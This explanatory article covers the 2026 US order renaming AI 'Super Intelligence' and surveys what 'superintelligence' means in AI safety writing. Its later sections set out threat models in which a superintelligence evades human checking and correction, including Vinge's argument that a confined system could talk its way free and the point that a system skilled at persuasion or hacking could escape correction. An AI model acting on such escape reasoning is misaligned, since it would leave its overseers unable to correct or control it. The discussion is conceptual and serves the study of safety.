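# Calling Current AI "Superintelligence": the 2026 US Renaming and What the Term Means in AI Safety

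## How the US government came to call AI "Super Intelligence"

US federal agencies must use the name "Super Intelligence" (SI) for what most of the world calls artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump imposed the name on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (the renaming order). An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds federal departments and agencies, but it cannot amend an act of Congress and does not govern the words that companies, newspapers or private citizens use.

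AI safety researchers had already used "superintelligence" for years to mean a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, and many of them regard such a system as a possible threat to human survival. The government's term sounds the same, though the spelling usually distinguishes the two in print. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the technology industry typically writes one word, while Trump's term is two capitalized words. Writers don't always follow this convention. The same article describes the order as replacing AI with "SI or superintelligence", and *Trump crea la ‘Fuerza de la Superinteligencia’* (Sustaita, 2026), a Spanish-language report from the news agency EFE, uses the single word *superinteligencia* for the government's label.

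### The older vocabulary

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). McCarthy and three co-authors wanted a small group to spend the summer of 1956 working on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The term was first a title for this research programme, and people only later applied it to the things the programme produced.

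Most of the AI now in the news consists of models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago is unremarkable today. The US government is nonetheless working on a fixed test. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark. The NSA will use it to test new models and inform developers "as appropriate" when one counts as a frontier model. Developers in the framework may also ask in advance how the NSA is likely to classify a model still in development.

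An agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps. Software around the model gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a place to run code. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent, depending on which tools it has and how much it is allowed to do on its own.

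Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Writers usually place superintelligence a step above AGI. The government's term does not indicate a level of capability, since agencies are to use it for both weak and strong systems.

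### From the UN speech to the signing

Until the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration used the ordinary term "artificial intelligence". For example, the president's executive order of 2 June appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Trump announced the change in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He spoke for 37 minutes, mostly about other subjects. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) puts Iran and Ukraine first in its summary and includes AI as one further topic. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, he told the assembly that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

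A day later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the UN Security Council on AI and international security. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), he argued that continued advances promise economic growth and scientific discovery, and that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. He also pointed to US work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement against harmful uses. The new name thus reached the UN together with a policy of light regulation, and Wiley expects the speech's points to shape whatever legal definition of SI the administration proposes.

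Trump then put the wording to a vote on Truth Social. Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The only other option was "superior intelligence", so nobody could vote to keep the old name. The result is also a poor guide to what Americans in general would prefer, because the voters were followers of Trump's account who chose to take part. Stanciuc adds that the order cites no other consultation.

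Trump signed the order on Tuesday 29 September, one week after the speech. The heads of the largest AI and technology companies were at the White House that day for a working lunch, and technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement, which was separate from the order according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Giella compares the order with Trump's earlier orders renaming the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and the Department of Defense the Department of War. The White House says the old name now understates what the systems can do, but EFE reports that the administration wanted to improve AI's image while criticism of the industry was growing.

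### What the order requires

The central sentence of the order applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". In it, Trump makes it administration policy that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The sentence also says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in *Confused Trump Tells Fox Host Feds Are Watching Her Words* (Ornedo, 2026). Without the legal limit, this second provision, read literally, would have officials ignore a phrase that appears in the statutes they administer.

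Agencies must use the new term in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The requirement is not retroactive. According to Wiley's lawyers, existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants, presidential actions and technical documents keep their wording unless an agency, the president or Congress amends them. Trump's June order therefore keeps its title. An agency that issued a regulation on "artificial intelligence" in 2025 does not have to change the text, but it should use "SI" in a 2027 press release about that regulation.

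The order applies the new name to everything federal law already calls artificial intelligence. A system does not need any particular level of capability to qualify, and the renaming does not change which systems the law covers. Giella quotes a passage from the order's preamble in which the president writes that frontier systems now go well beyond copying or automating single pieces of human thought, and that such technologies increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". The definition agencies have to apply is broader than the preamble suggests, since it also includes modest prediction software.

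That definition may be temporary. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and say whether it should replace the one now in the statute. Counted from the signing, that period ends on 28 November. He was also to recommend further steps to put the definition into effect across the executive branch.

Some agencies began adopting the new term at once. By 2 October, when Wiley published its summary, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's voluntary AI standards, had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the term. Wiley expected solicitations, guidance and procurement papers to follow, and warned that federal language could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes, which all still use "AI".

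### October to December 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a committee to coordinate AI policy across the White House and the federal government. According to EFE's translation of his Truth Social post, its task is to keep the United States ahead in a technology that many people rank above the Industrial Revolution and the internet, while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. The committee also handles the executive branch's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and AI companies. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

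EFE names four leaders, from quite different corners of government:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the group
- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Giella calls the body the "Super Intelligence Task Force" and credits it with recent guidance on corporate compliance. But that guidance was published under the name of a Justice Department task force, so two groups probably have nearly the same name.

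Leaders of several large technology companies quickly adopted the term. Novak (2026), in *You'll Never Guess Who Trump Is Now Calling 'THE ENEMY'*, lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, who said he would rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon told Fox News the same week that he liked "SI". They all run businesses with a lot at stake in federal policy, and Novak treats their use of the term as surrender rather than conviction.

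On Thursday 8 October, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" to be "THE ENEMY!" No order or penalty accompanied the post. The renaming order binds only federal employees, but the post applied to anyone who used the old term, which also appears in the US Code.

Trump next targeted newspapers' use of the old term. On 27 October, during a quarrel with The Wall Street Journal, he said he would be banning it, according to *Trump Declares War on Two Words in Bizarre Spat With Murdoch Paper* (Rosciglione, 2026). The conservative site Townhall also carried the statement, in *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term* (Charles, 2026). A president can tell his own agencies which words to use, but he has no comparable power over newspapers, because the First Amendment protects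 their choice of words.

The dispute resumed a month later. In a Truth Social post on Saturday 28 November, Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and the Journal "go out of their way to use Artificial Intelligence (AI)", then said it did not matter because the better name would win: "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" In a second post, he criticised Shannon Bream, the host of *Fox News Sunday*, for repeatedly saying "artificial". He wrote that somebody should explain the correct term to her, and that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". Ornedo could not establish what prompted the posts. Bream's programme had carried a segment on AI the previous weekend, when her guest was Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force.

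The mention of the SEC puzzled people because the commission regulates securities markets and has little authority over broadcasters. Ornedo points out that the Federal Communications Commission oversees broadcast content and licences. Charles Gasparino of Fox Business guessed that Trump meant the SEC could require the term in public companies' mandatory disclosures, an idea Gasparino considered a waste of time. The evidence for the SEC plan is Trump's own statement, and the headline of Bramwell (2026), *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term*, attributes the claim to him.

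In November, criticism began to come from people who would normally take the president's side or at least stay quiet. *Fox News Turns On Trump After ‘Idiotic’ Online Rant* (Francis, 2026) collects some of their replies. Brit Hume, chief political analyst at Fox News, answered that Trump was free to use his name for the technology and everyone else was free to use theirs, and that "no government agency can make any name for it mandatory". Gasparino said he looked forward to breaking any such rule on First Amendment grounds. Kacee Allen, an "America First" podcaster, recalled that Trump's movement had for years called itself the party of free speech. These critics objected to making the name compulsory, and their objections did not depend on whether the systems deserve to be called super.

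Trump was still arguing for the new name on Friday 4 December. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, calling the name much more accurate. This time he also said that the technology might at times be "too super", so some care was needed.

By then officials had mostly complied, in Giella's assessment, but unevenly. The State Department's web page for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, described it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their names. One was AI-extended Interfacial Separations, whose acronym, AXIS, would no longer match its name if "AI" were replaced. The White House's web page for the order itself, *Inaugurating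 the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), appeared beneath a menu that listed "Lead the World in AI" as a top priority.

Other parts of American government declined to adopt the new term. On 30 September, the day after the signing, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government adopts. On 1 December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that members of Congress would not use "SI" from the new year, except perhaps for a frontier language model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was using "super intelligence" in its older sense.

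## What "superintelligence" means in AI safety

The "high bar" that Lieu had in mind dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Safety researchers still use Good's idea, now under the name "superintelligence". He defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would far outdo even the cleverest person alive at every kind of intellectual work. The definition doesn't include consciousness, a robot body or danger. Good and later writers introduced the danger in arguments that build on the definition.

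### Faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented a similar idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create "superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He included any entity with "greater than human intelligence", but did not specify which humans it had to outperform, at which tasks, or by how much. The entity could be a computer program, but Vinge also thought that large computer networks might "wake up", that people might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or that biologists might improve the human brain.

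Within this loose category, Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equal to a human's but much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is harder to describe, so he explained it by analogy. A dog's mind, running at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would probably never arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

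The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* did more than any other work to popularize the term. Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this in a collection of competing definitions. "Virtually all" allows a few gaps, so a system that wrote bad poetry might still count. "Humans" is a vaguer benchmark than the cleverest man in Good's definition, and "greatly" is not quantified.

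Bostrom then described three forms that such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind does, but much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in a wiki that the effective altruism community maintains. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third form as thinking at least as fast as a person but being "qualitatively much more intelligent". It corresponds roughly to Vinge's strong kind.

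The three forms suit different jobs. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. A collective does best on work that people can split into parts and do in parallel, though it loses some effort to communication between the parts. But Bostrom argued that any of the forms could eventually create the others, so given enough time they could all accomplish the same things. A system could therefore be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense even if a human with more time could have had all the same thoughts.

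### Narrow and general ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, gave a stricter definition in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last updated in 2016. He grades a machine separately in each domain, or class of problems. A "weakly superhuman" machine beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" machine beats every human by a significant margin. In some domains no margin is possible. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the best a machine can do there is play optimally. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, whereas Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually" all of them.

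Grading domain by domain shows why a long list of machine victories does not add up to superintelligence. The clearest treatment of this point comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task in comparison with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The performance scale has these steps above ordinary software:

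- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than 100% of humans

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are narrow superhuman systems at Level 5. Each outperforms every human at its own task but can't do unrelated ones, such as writing a business letter. Morris and colleagues call the general version of Level 5 "Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". To reach it, a system has to outperform everyone on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared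 with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

An obvious objection to the general column is that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so "smarter than humans" may not mean anything. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is simply the smarter one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, respond in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a comparison is hard when each sister is better at one thing, but say it is silly to call them equal if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand. This reply works for a system that is far ahead of humans at nearly everything. It helps much less with a system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, which is one reason the definitions require such breadth.

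The book defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Its stated concern is machines smarter than humanity collectively, which is a higher bar than that definition.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the target of the ban as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A ban on such systems would not cover AlphaFold or most of the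 software that companies sell as AI.

In June 2026, another group at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter definition than any of these. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a superintelligence to exceed what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, spending ten years on a single problem. The superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because people get more capable as their tools improve, and a team with no limit on its tools could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

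### Comparing the definitions

The table compares the definitions on four questions. "Acting" means carrying out plans in the world rather than answering questions or solving problems on paper.

| Definition | How broad? | By what margin? | Compared with whom? | Does acting count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | The cleverest person | No mention of it |
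| Vinge (1993) | Unspecified | Any margin; "strong" means a difference in kind | Humans in general | Not a condition |
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Humans in general | Only cognitive performance counts |
| Yudkowsky (2016) | All cognitive domains | Significant, or perfect performance where nobody can do better | All humans | Yes, through planning |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any margin | Every adult with the relevant skill | No; autonomy has its own scale |
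| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Almost every mental task | Any margin, though they worry about much more | Every human | Yes, as "steering" |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | All humans | No mention of it |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Better results, about ten times faster | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | In part; they set robotics aside |

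The definitions agree most closely on breadth. All those in the table except Vinge's require superhuman ability across most or nearly all intellectual work, and none would include a system that is superhuman only in a narrow area. But "most" is weaker than "all", so a system could reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scheme with weaknesses that would disqualify it under Yudkowsky's definition.

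The definitions differ more on whom the machine has to beat. Suppose a system equalled the best human expert in every field but surpassed none. It would fail Good's test because it would only match the cleverest person. Morris and colleagues would put it no higher than Level 4. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and their own definition, but do not add a level for it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, takes the stricter view, reserving the word for intellectual feats beyond any human or "even collection of humans".

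Nobody has turned "greatly" or "significantly" into a number, and there may be no natural place to draw the line. Genewein and colleagues take their bearings from the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical measure of general intelligence named after two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is how well the agent does on the task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks carry more weight than complicated ones. No computer can calculate the score exactly. Its use here is conceptual: it makes intelligence a continuous quantity, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions with a wide gap between them rather than points with precise values. A borderline case would therefore stay borderline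 however carefully people tested it.

Authors differ on whether superintelligence includes acting in the world, depending on what they use the word for. Morris and colleagues want to measure progress, so they grade what a system can do and treat how independently it acts as a separate matter. Yudkowsky and Soares want to predict what happens once a superintelligence exists. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from their book's website, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome, which makes choosing actions that work one of the two parts of intelligence.

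### Why the threshold matters: machines that design machines

Safety researchers have a special word for this level of ability because two arguments say that things change there. Good gave the first in the same article as the definition. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
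4. Those machines would be better designers still, and could repeat the step.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence "far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

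Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, including machine design, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on machine design. A system that excelled at AI research and was mediocre at everything else could start the same process.

How fast the process would go depends on the kind of feedback. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI already grows about tenfold a year, because better hardware (1.5 times a year), rising investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) multiply together. Steady multiplication of this sort is exponential growth. If AI systems also speed up the research that improves AI, the growth rate itself can rise as the systems improve, and growth becomes hyperbolic. In the simplest version, capability x increases at a rate of kx², which gives

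x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. At time 1/(kx₀) the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. This is the mathematical "singularity" behind the popular use of the word. Nobody expects a real system to get there, since it would run out of energy, chips or something else first. The dispute is over how far it would get before that.

The main objection is that research gets harder as it goes on. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant scientific and technological advances using four different lists, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total output of important discoveries hardly changed. Another commenter, a physicist who works on graphene, described the same pattern in that field.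 The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, needed a sheet of graphene and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable paper could require a nearly flawless stack of several materials with wires in exact positions. If AI research is like this, thousands of tireless machine researchers might produce only a modest improvement, and each generation of machines would add less than the one before. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's related point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and that growth in natural systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve.

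They reply that AI adds research effort while the problems get harder, and that the outcome depends on which happens faster. They think the difference is very hard to measure early on, when a small error in either rate produces a large error in the forecast. The history of human science may also be a poor guide. The commenter with the four lists blamed scientists' inability to keep up with each other's work, which leaves most findings unread, rather than a shortage of good ideas. Digital systems would suffer less from this because one copy can pass its full memory to another. But that answers only part of the objection, since the graphene experiments became harder for reasons unrelated to unread papers.

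Diminishing returns are a better argument against an intelligence explosion than against superintelligence, because progress that slows every year can still pass the human level and keep going. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems.

### Why the threshold matters: checking and correcting

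The second argument is that past the threshold people can no longer recognise problems, so having time to fix them is no use. People oversee a machine by examining what it does, noticing mistakes and correcting them. This requires someone who knows better than the machine, as someone does with a calculator or a chatbot. By definition, nobody knows better than a superintelligence about anything that matters.

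Yudkowsky makes this precise with two conditions that a superintelligence should almost always meet. The first concerns beliefs. A superintelligence might be unable to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the sun, but no human should be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would already have taken any such reason into account. The second concerns plans. Suppose that the system is pursuing a goal U and someone claims that it will follow plan π₀. If a person can think of another plan, π₁, that promises more of the goal, so that

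E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]

then the claim is probably wrong. The system would have found π₁ too, or something better. Now let the goal be one that people would want to stop. Any safeguard they think of is one that the system could have foreseen, and any weakness they spot in its plan is one that it would already have repaired.

In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, since they would need to play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Likewise, a more capable AI's individual actions would be harder to predict, but its success would be easier to predict.

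Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by locking the system up and using only its answers. Vinge argued in 1993 that this would fail. He compared the system to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge thought building in strict rules would fail too, because rules tight enough to be safe would make the system less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

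The argument so far shows that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence, but not that there would be one, since a system that wanted what people want would not need correcting. Yudkowsky and Soares address this by distinguishing predicting from steering. Minds that are very good at predicting the world end up with similar predictions, because there is only one world to be right about, but minds that are very good at steering it can pursue entirely different goals. Training a system to be highly capable therefore does not by itself ensure that it has the right goals. They conclude, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

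A Lawfare review of the book calls that thesis unproven and lists three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The second question is partly about the limits of intelligence. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that there is a limit to how well any mind can do some of the things we care about. Humans already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, and the behaviour of a human brain may be too hard for any mind to predict in detail. If the limits are low in the domains that decide who has power, a superintelligence might be only a little better at them than people are.

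Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits but argues that they need not be low. He gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot to walk into with a flame-retardant suit. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers safety from the existence of limits, but it doesn't show how high the limits are. Evidence from chess can't establish that for politics or war, because chess has fixed rules and complete information. The review's third question is its strongest, and Yudkowsky's entry partly supports it. He expects most problems of this kind to appear before full superintelligence, so researchers may get to study them in weaker systems whose mistakes people can still catch. Neither side can demonstrate whether researchers would learn enough in time.

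Yudkowsky uses the same observation to suggest that his colleagues name the specific ability that causes a safety problem instead of assuming superintelligence, which is usually enough to make the problem appear but rarely necessary. A system with superhuman skill at persuasion or at breaking into computers could escape correction even if it were hopeless at most other things. The term "superintelligence" marks the point beyond which both arguments should apply in full, and was not meant to imply that everything below that point is safe.

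### How companies used the word before 2026

Technology companies began using "superintelligence" for something they intended to build. In May 2023, OpenAI said that superintelligence, by which it meant systems well beyond AGI, might be achievable within ten years. The following year its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was possibly "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years), according to Salim's *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024). In both forecasts, the term referred to a future system and largely kept the meaning safety researchers gave it.

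The meaning of "AGI" was less stable than that of "superintelligence". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match that to their Level 4, just below superintelligence, while other writers use AGI for something much closer to an average person. In December 2024, news outlets reported that under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. If "superintelligence" means the step after AGI, all of this uncertainty applies to it too.

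Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had set up a team inside the company to work on "safe superintelligence". By October 2024, according to Salim, Sutskever and his team had raised a billion dollars for their own start-up, Safe Superintelligence. The name keeps the older sense of the term, since specifying "safe" implies that superintelligence could be dangerous. It also presents superintelligence as a company's product, whereas Good and Vinge had described reaching it as a turning point for the species.

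Meta changed the meaning of the word. When it reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in June 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that the term had no agreed formal definition, though people typically used it for an intelligence far beyond humans in virtually all domains. A month later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He described everyone having their own superintelligence, which "helps you achieve your goals" and helps you "be a better friend to those you care about". He wrote that the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them", and he expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does.

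The essay names no task on which a personal superintelligence must outperform anyone. Both a good personal assistant and a system that could outthink humanity would fit the description, so readers can't tell from the essay whether Meta has built one. Zuckerberg also mentions "novel safety concerns" and promises that Meta will be careful about what it releases openly.

Microsoft published its version, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), on 6 November 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, starts from a conventional definition in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes "far beyond that performance". He also takes the loss of control seriously. He writes that people would have to contain and align such a system "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he has met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert,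 has a reassuring answer about how to do it.

He then proposes building something different, "humanist superintelligence", which he defines as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". These systems would "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. His main example is "medical superintelligence", which he expects within a few years and describes as "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics". Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of a set of notoriously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at best. That result is impressive, but in Morris and colleagues' scheme the system counts as narrow AI, like Stockfish, and "expert level" is two levels below superhuman.

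Suleyman favours the narrower design because he thinks systems specialised in one domain are easier to contain. That is plausible, and many safety researchers would welcome such a design, but it gives up the generality that every strict definition requires. In another statement, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This definition does not compare AI with human ability. With it, Microsoft also made docility part of what the term means, whereas Good had treated docility as a condition for surviving an ultraintelligent machine.

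## The case for calling today's AI Super Intelligence

Meta and Microsoft had already loosened the meaning of "superintelligence" when Trump chose it, and his administration uses the word even more loosely. Its published reasons for the new name are mostly complaints that "artificial" makes real intelligence sound fake and that a term from the 1950s understates what the systems can now do. It doesn't argue that current systems meet any of the strict definitions of superintelligence. The administration also wants AI to grow fast and the United States to lead the field, and a confident name could help with both. These arguments are independent, so someone can agree that "artificial" was a poor choice in 1955 and still think "super" is a worse one.

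### Does "artificial" mean fake?

At the UN, Trump complained that the "use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake", then added, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing" (Schwartz, 2026, *'Artificial' or 'super'?*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on the day of the signing, makes a slightly different complaint, which Stanciuc summarizes as the old name implying that the tools merely copy human thinking. The complaints differ because a copy can be real without being original, as a printed copy of a poem is still a real poem that somebody else wrote.

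Both complaints have some merit. When a program finds an error in a tax return, the taxpayer owes the same amount whether or not the program "really" understands tax. As for copying, the game-playing program AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, so it had no human games to copy. Language models are a harder case for the White House, because their training begins with predicting huge quantities of human-written text. But developers then train them further by rewarding correct answers, and a model can reach a correct answer in a way that appears nowhere in that text.

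The history of the old name also gives the fact sheet some support. McCarthy and his co-authors described a machine that could "simulate" intelligence, and they defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Human behaviour was therefore the standard from the start, although McCarthy later wrote that researchers needn't limit themselves to methods found in living things.

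However, "artificial" can also mean "made by people". An artificial lake holds real water. In their 2010 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth separate the question of whether something is real or fake from whether it is natural or artificial, which Trump treats as the same question. A giant wave caused by a bomb in the ocean would be an artificial but real tsunami, while a mirage that looked like a tsunami would be natural but fake. Poole and Mackworth argue that intelligence can't be fake, since anything that acts intelligently is intelligent. This is close to Trump's own view, and they expressed it while using the term "artificial intelligence".

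A better argument for Trump would be that people hear "artificial" as "fake", even if the dictionary allows other meanings. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had the same worry. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he complained that "artificial" had a pejorative air, and recalled that he and his colleagues had preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes". But he noted that "simulate" had the same problem, because it can mean to put on a false appearance. He concluded that cleaning up the phrase "artificial intelligence" might be easier than getting rid of it.

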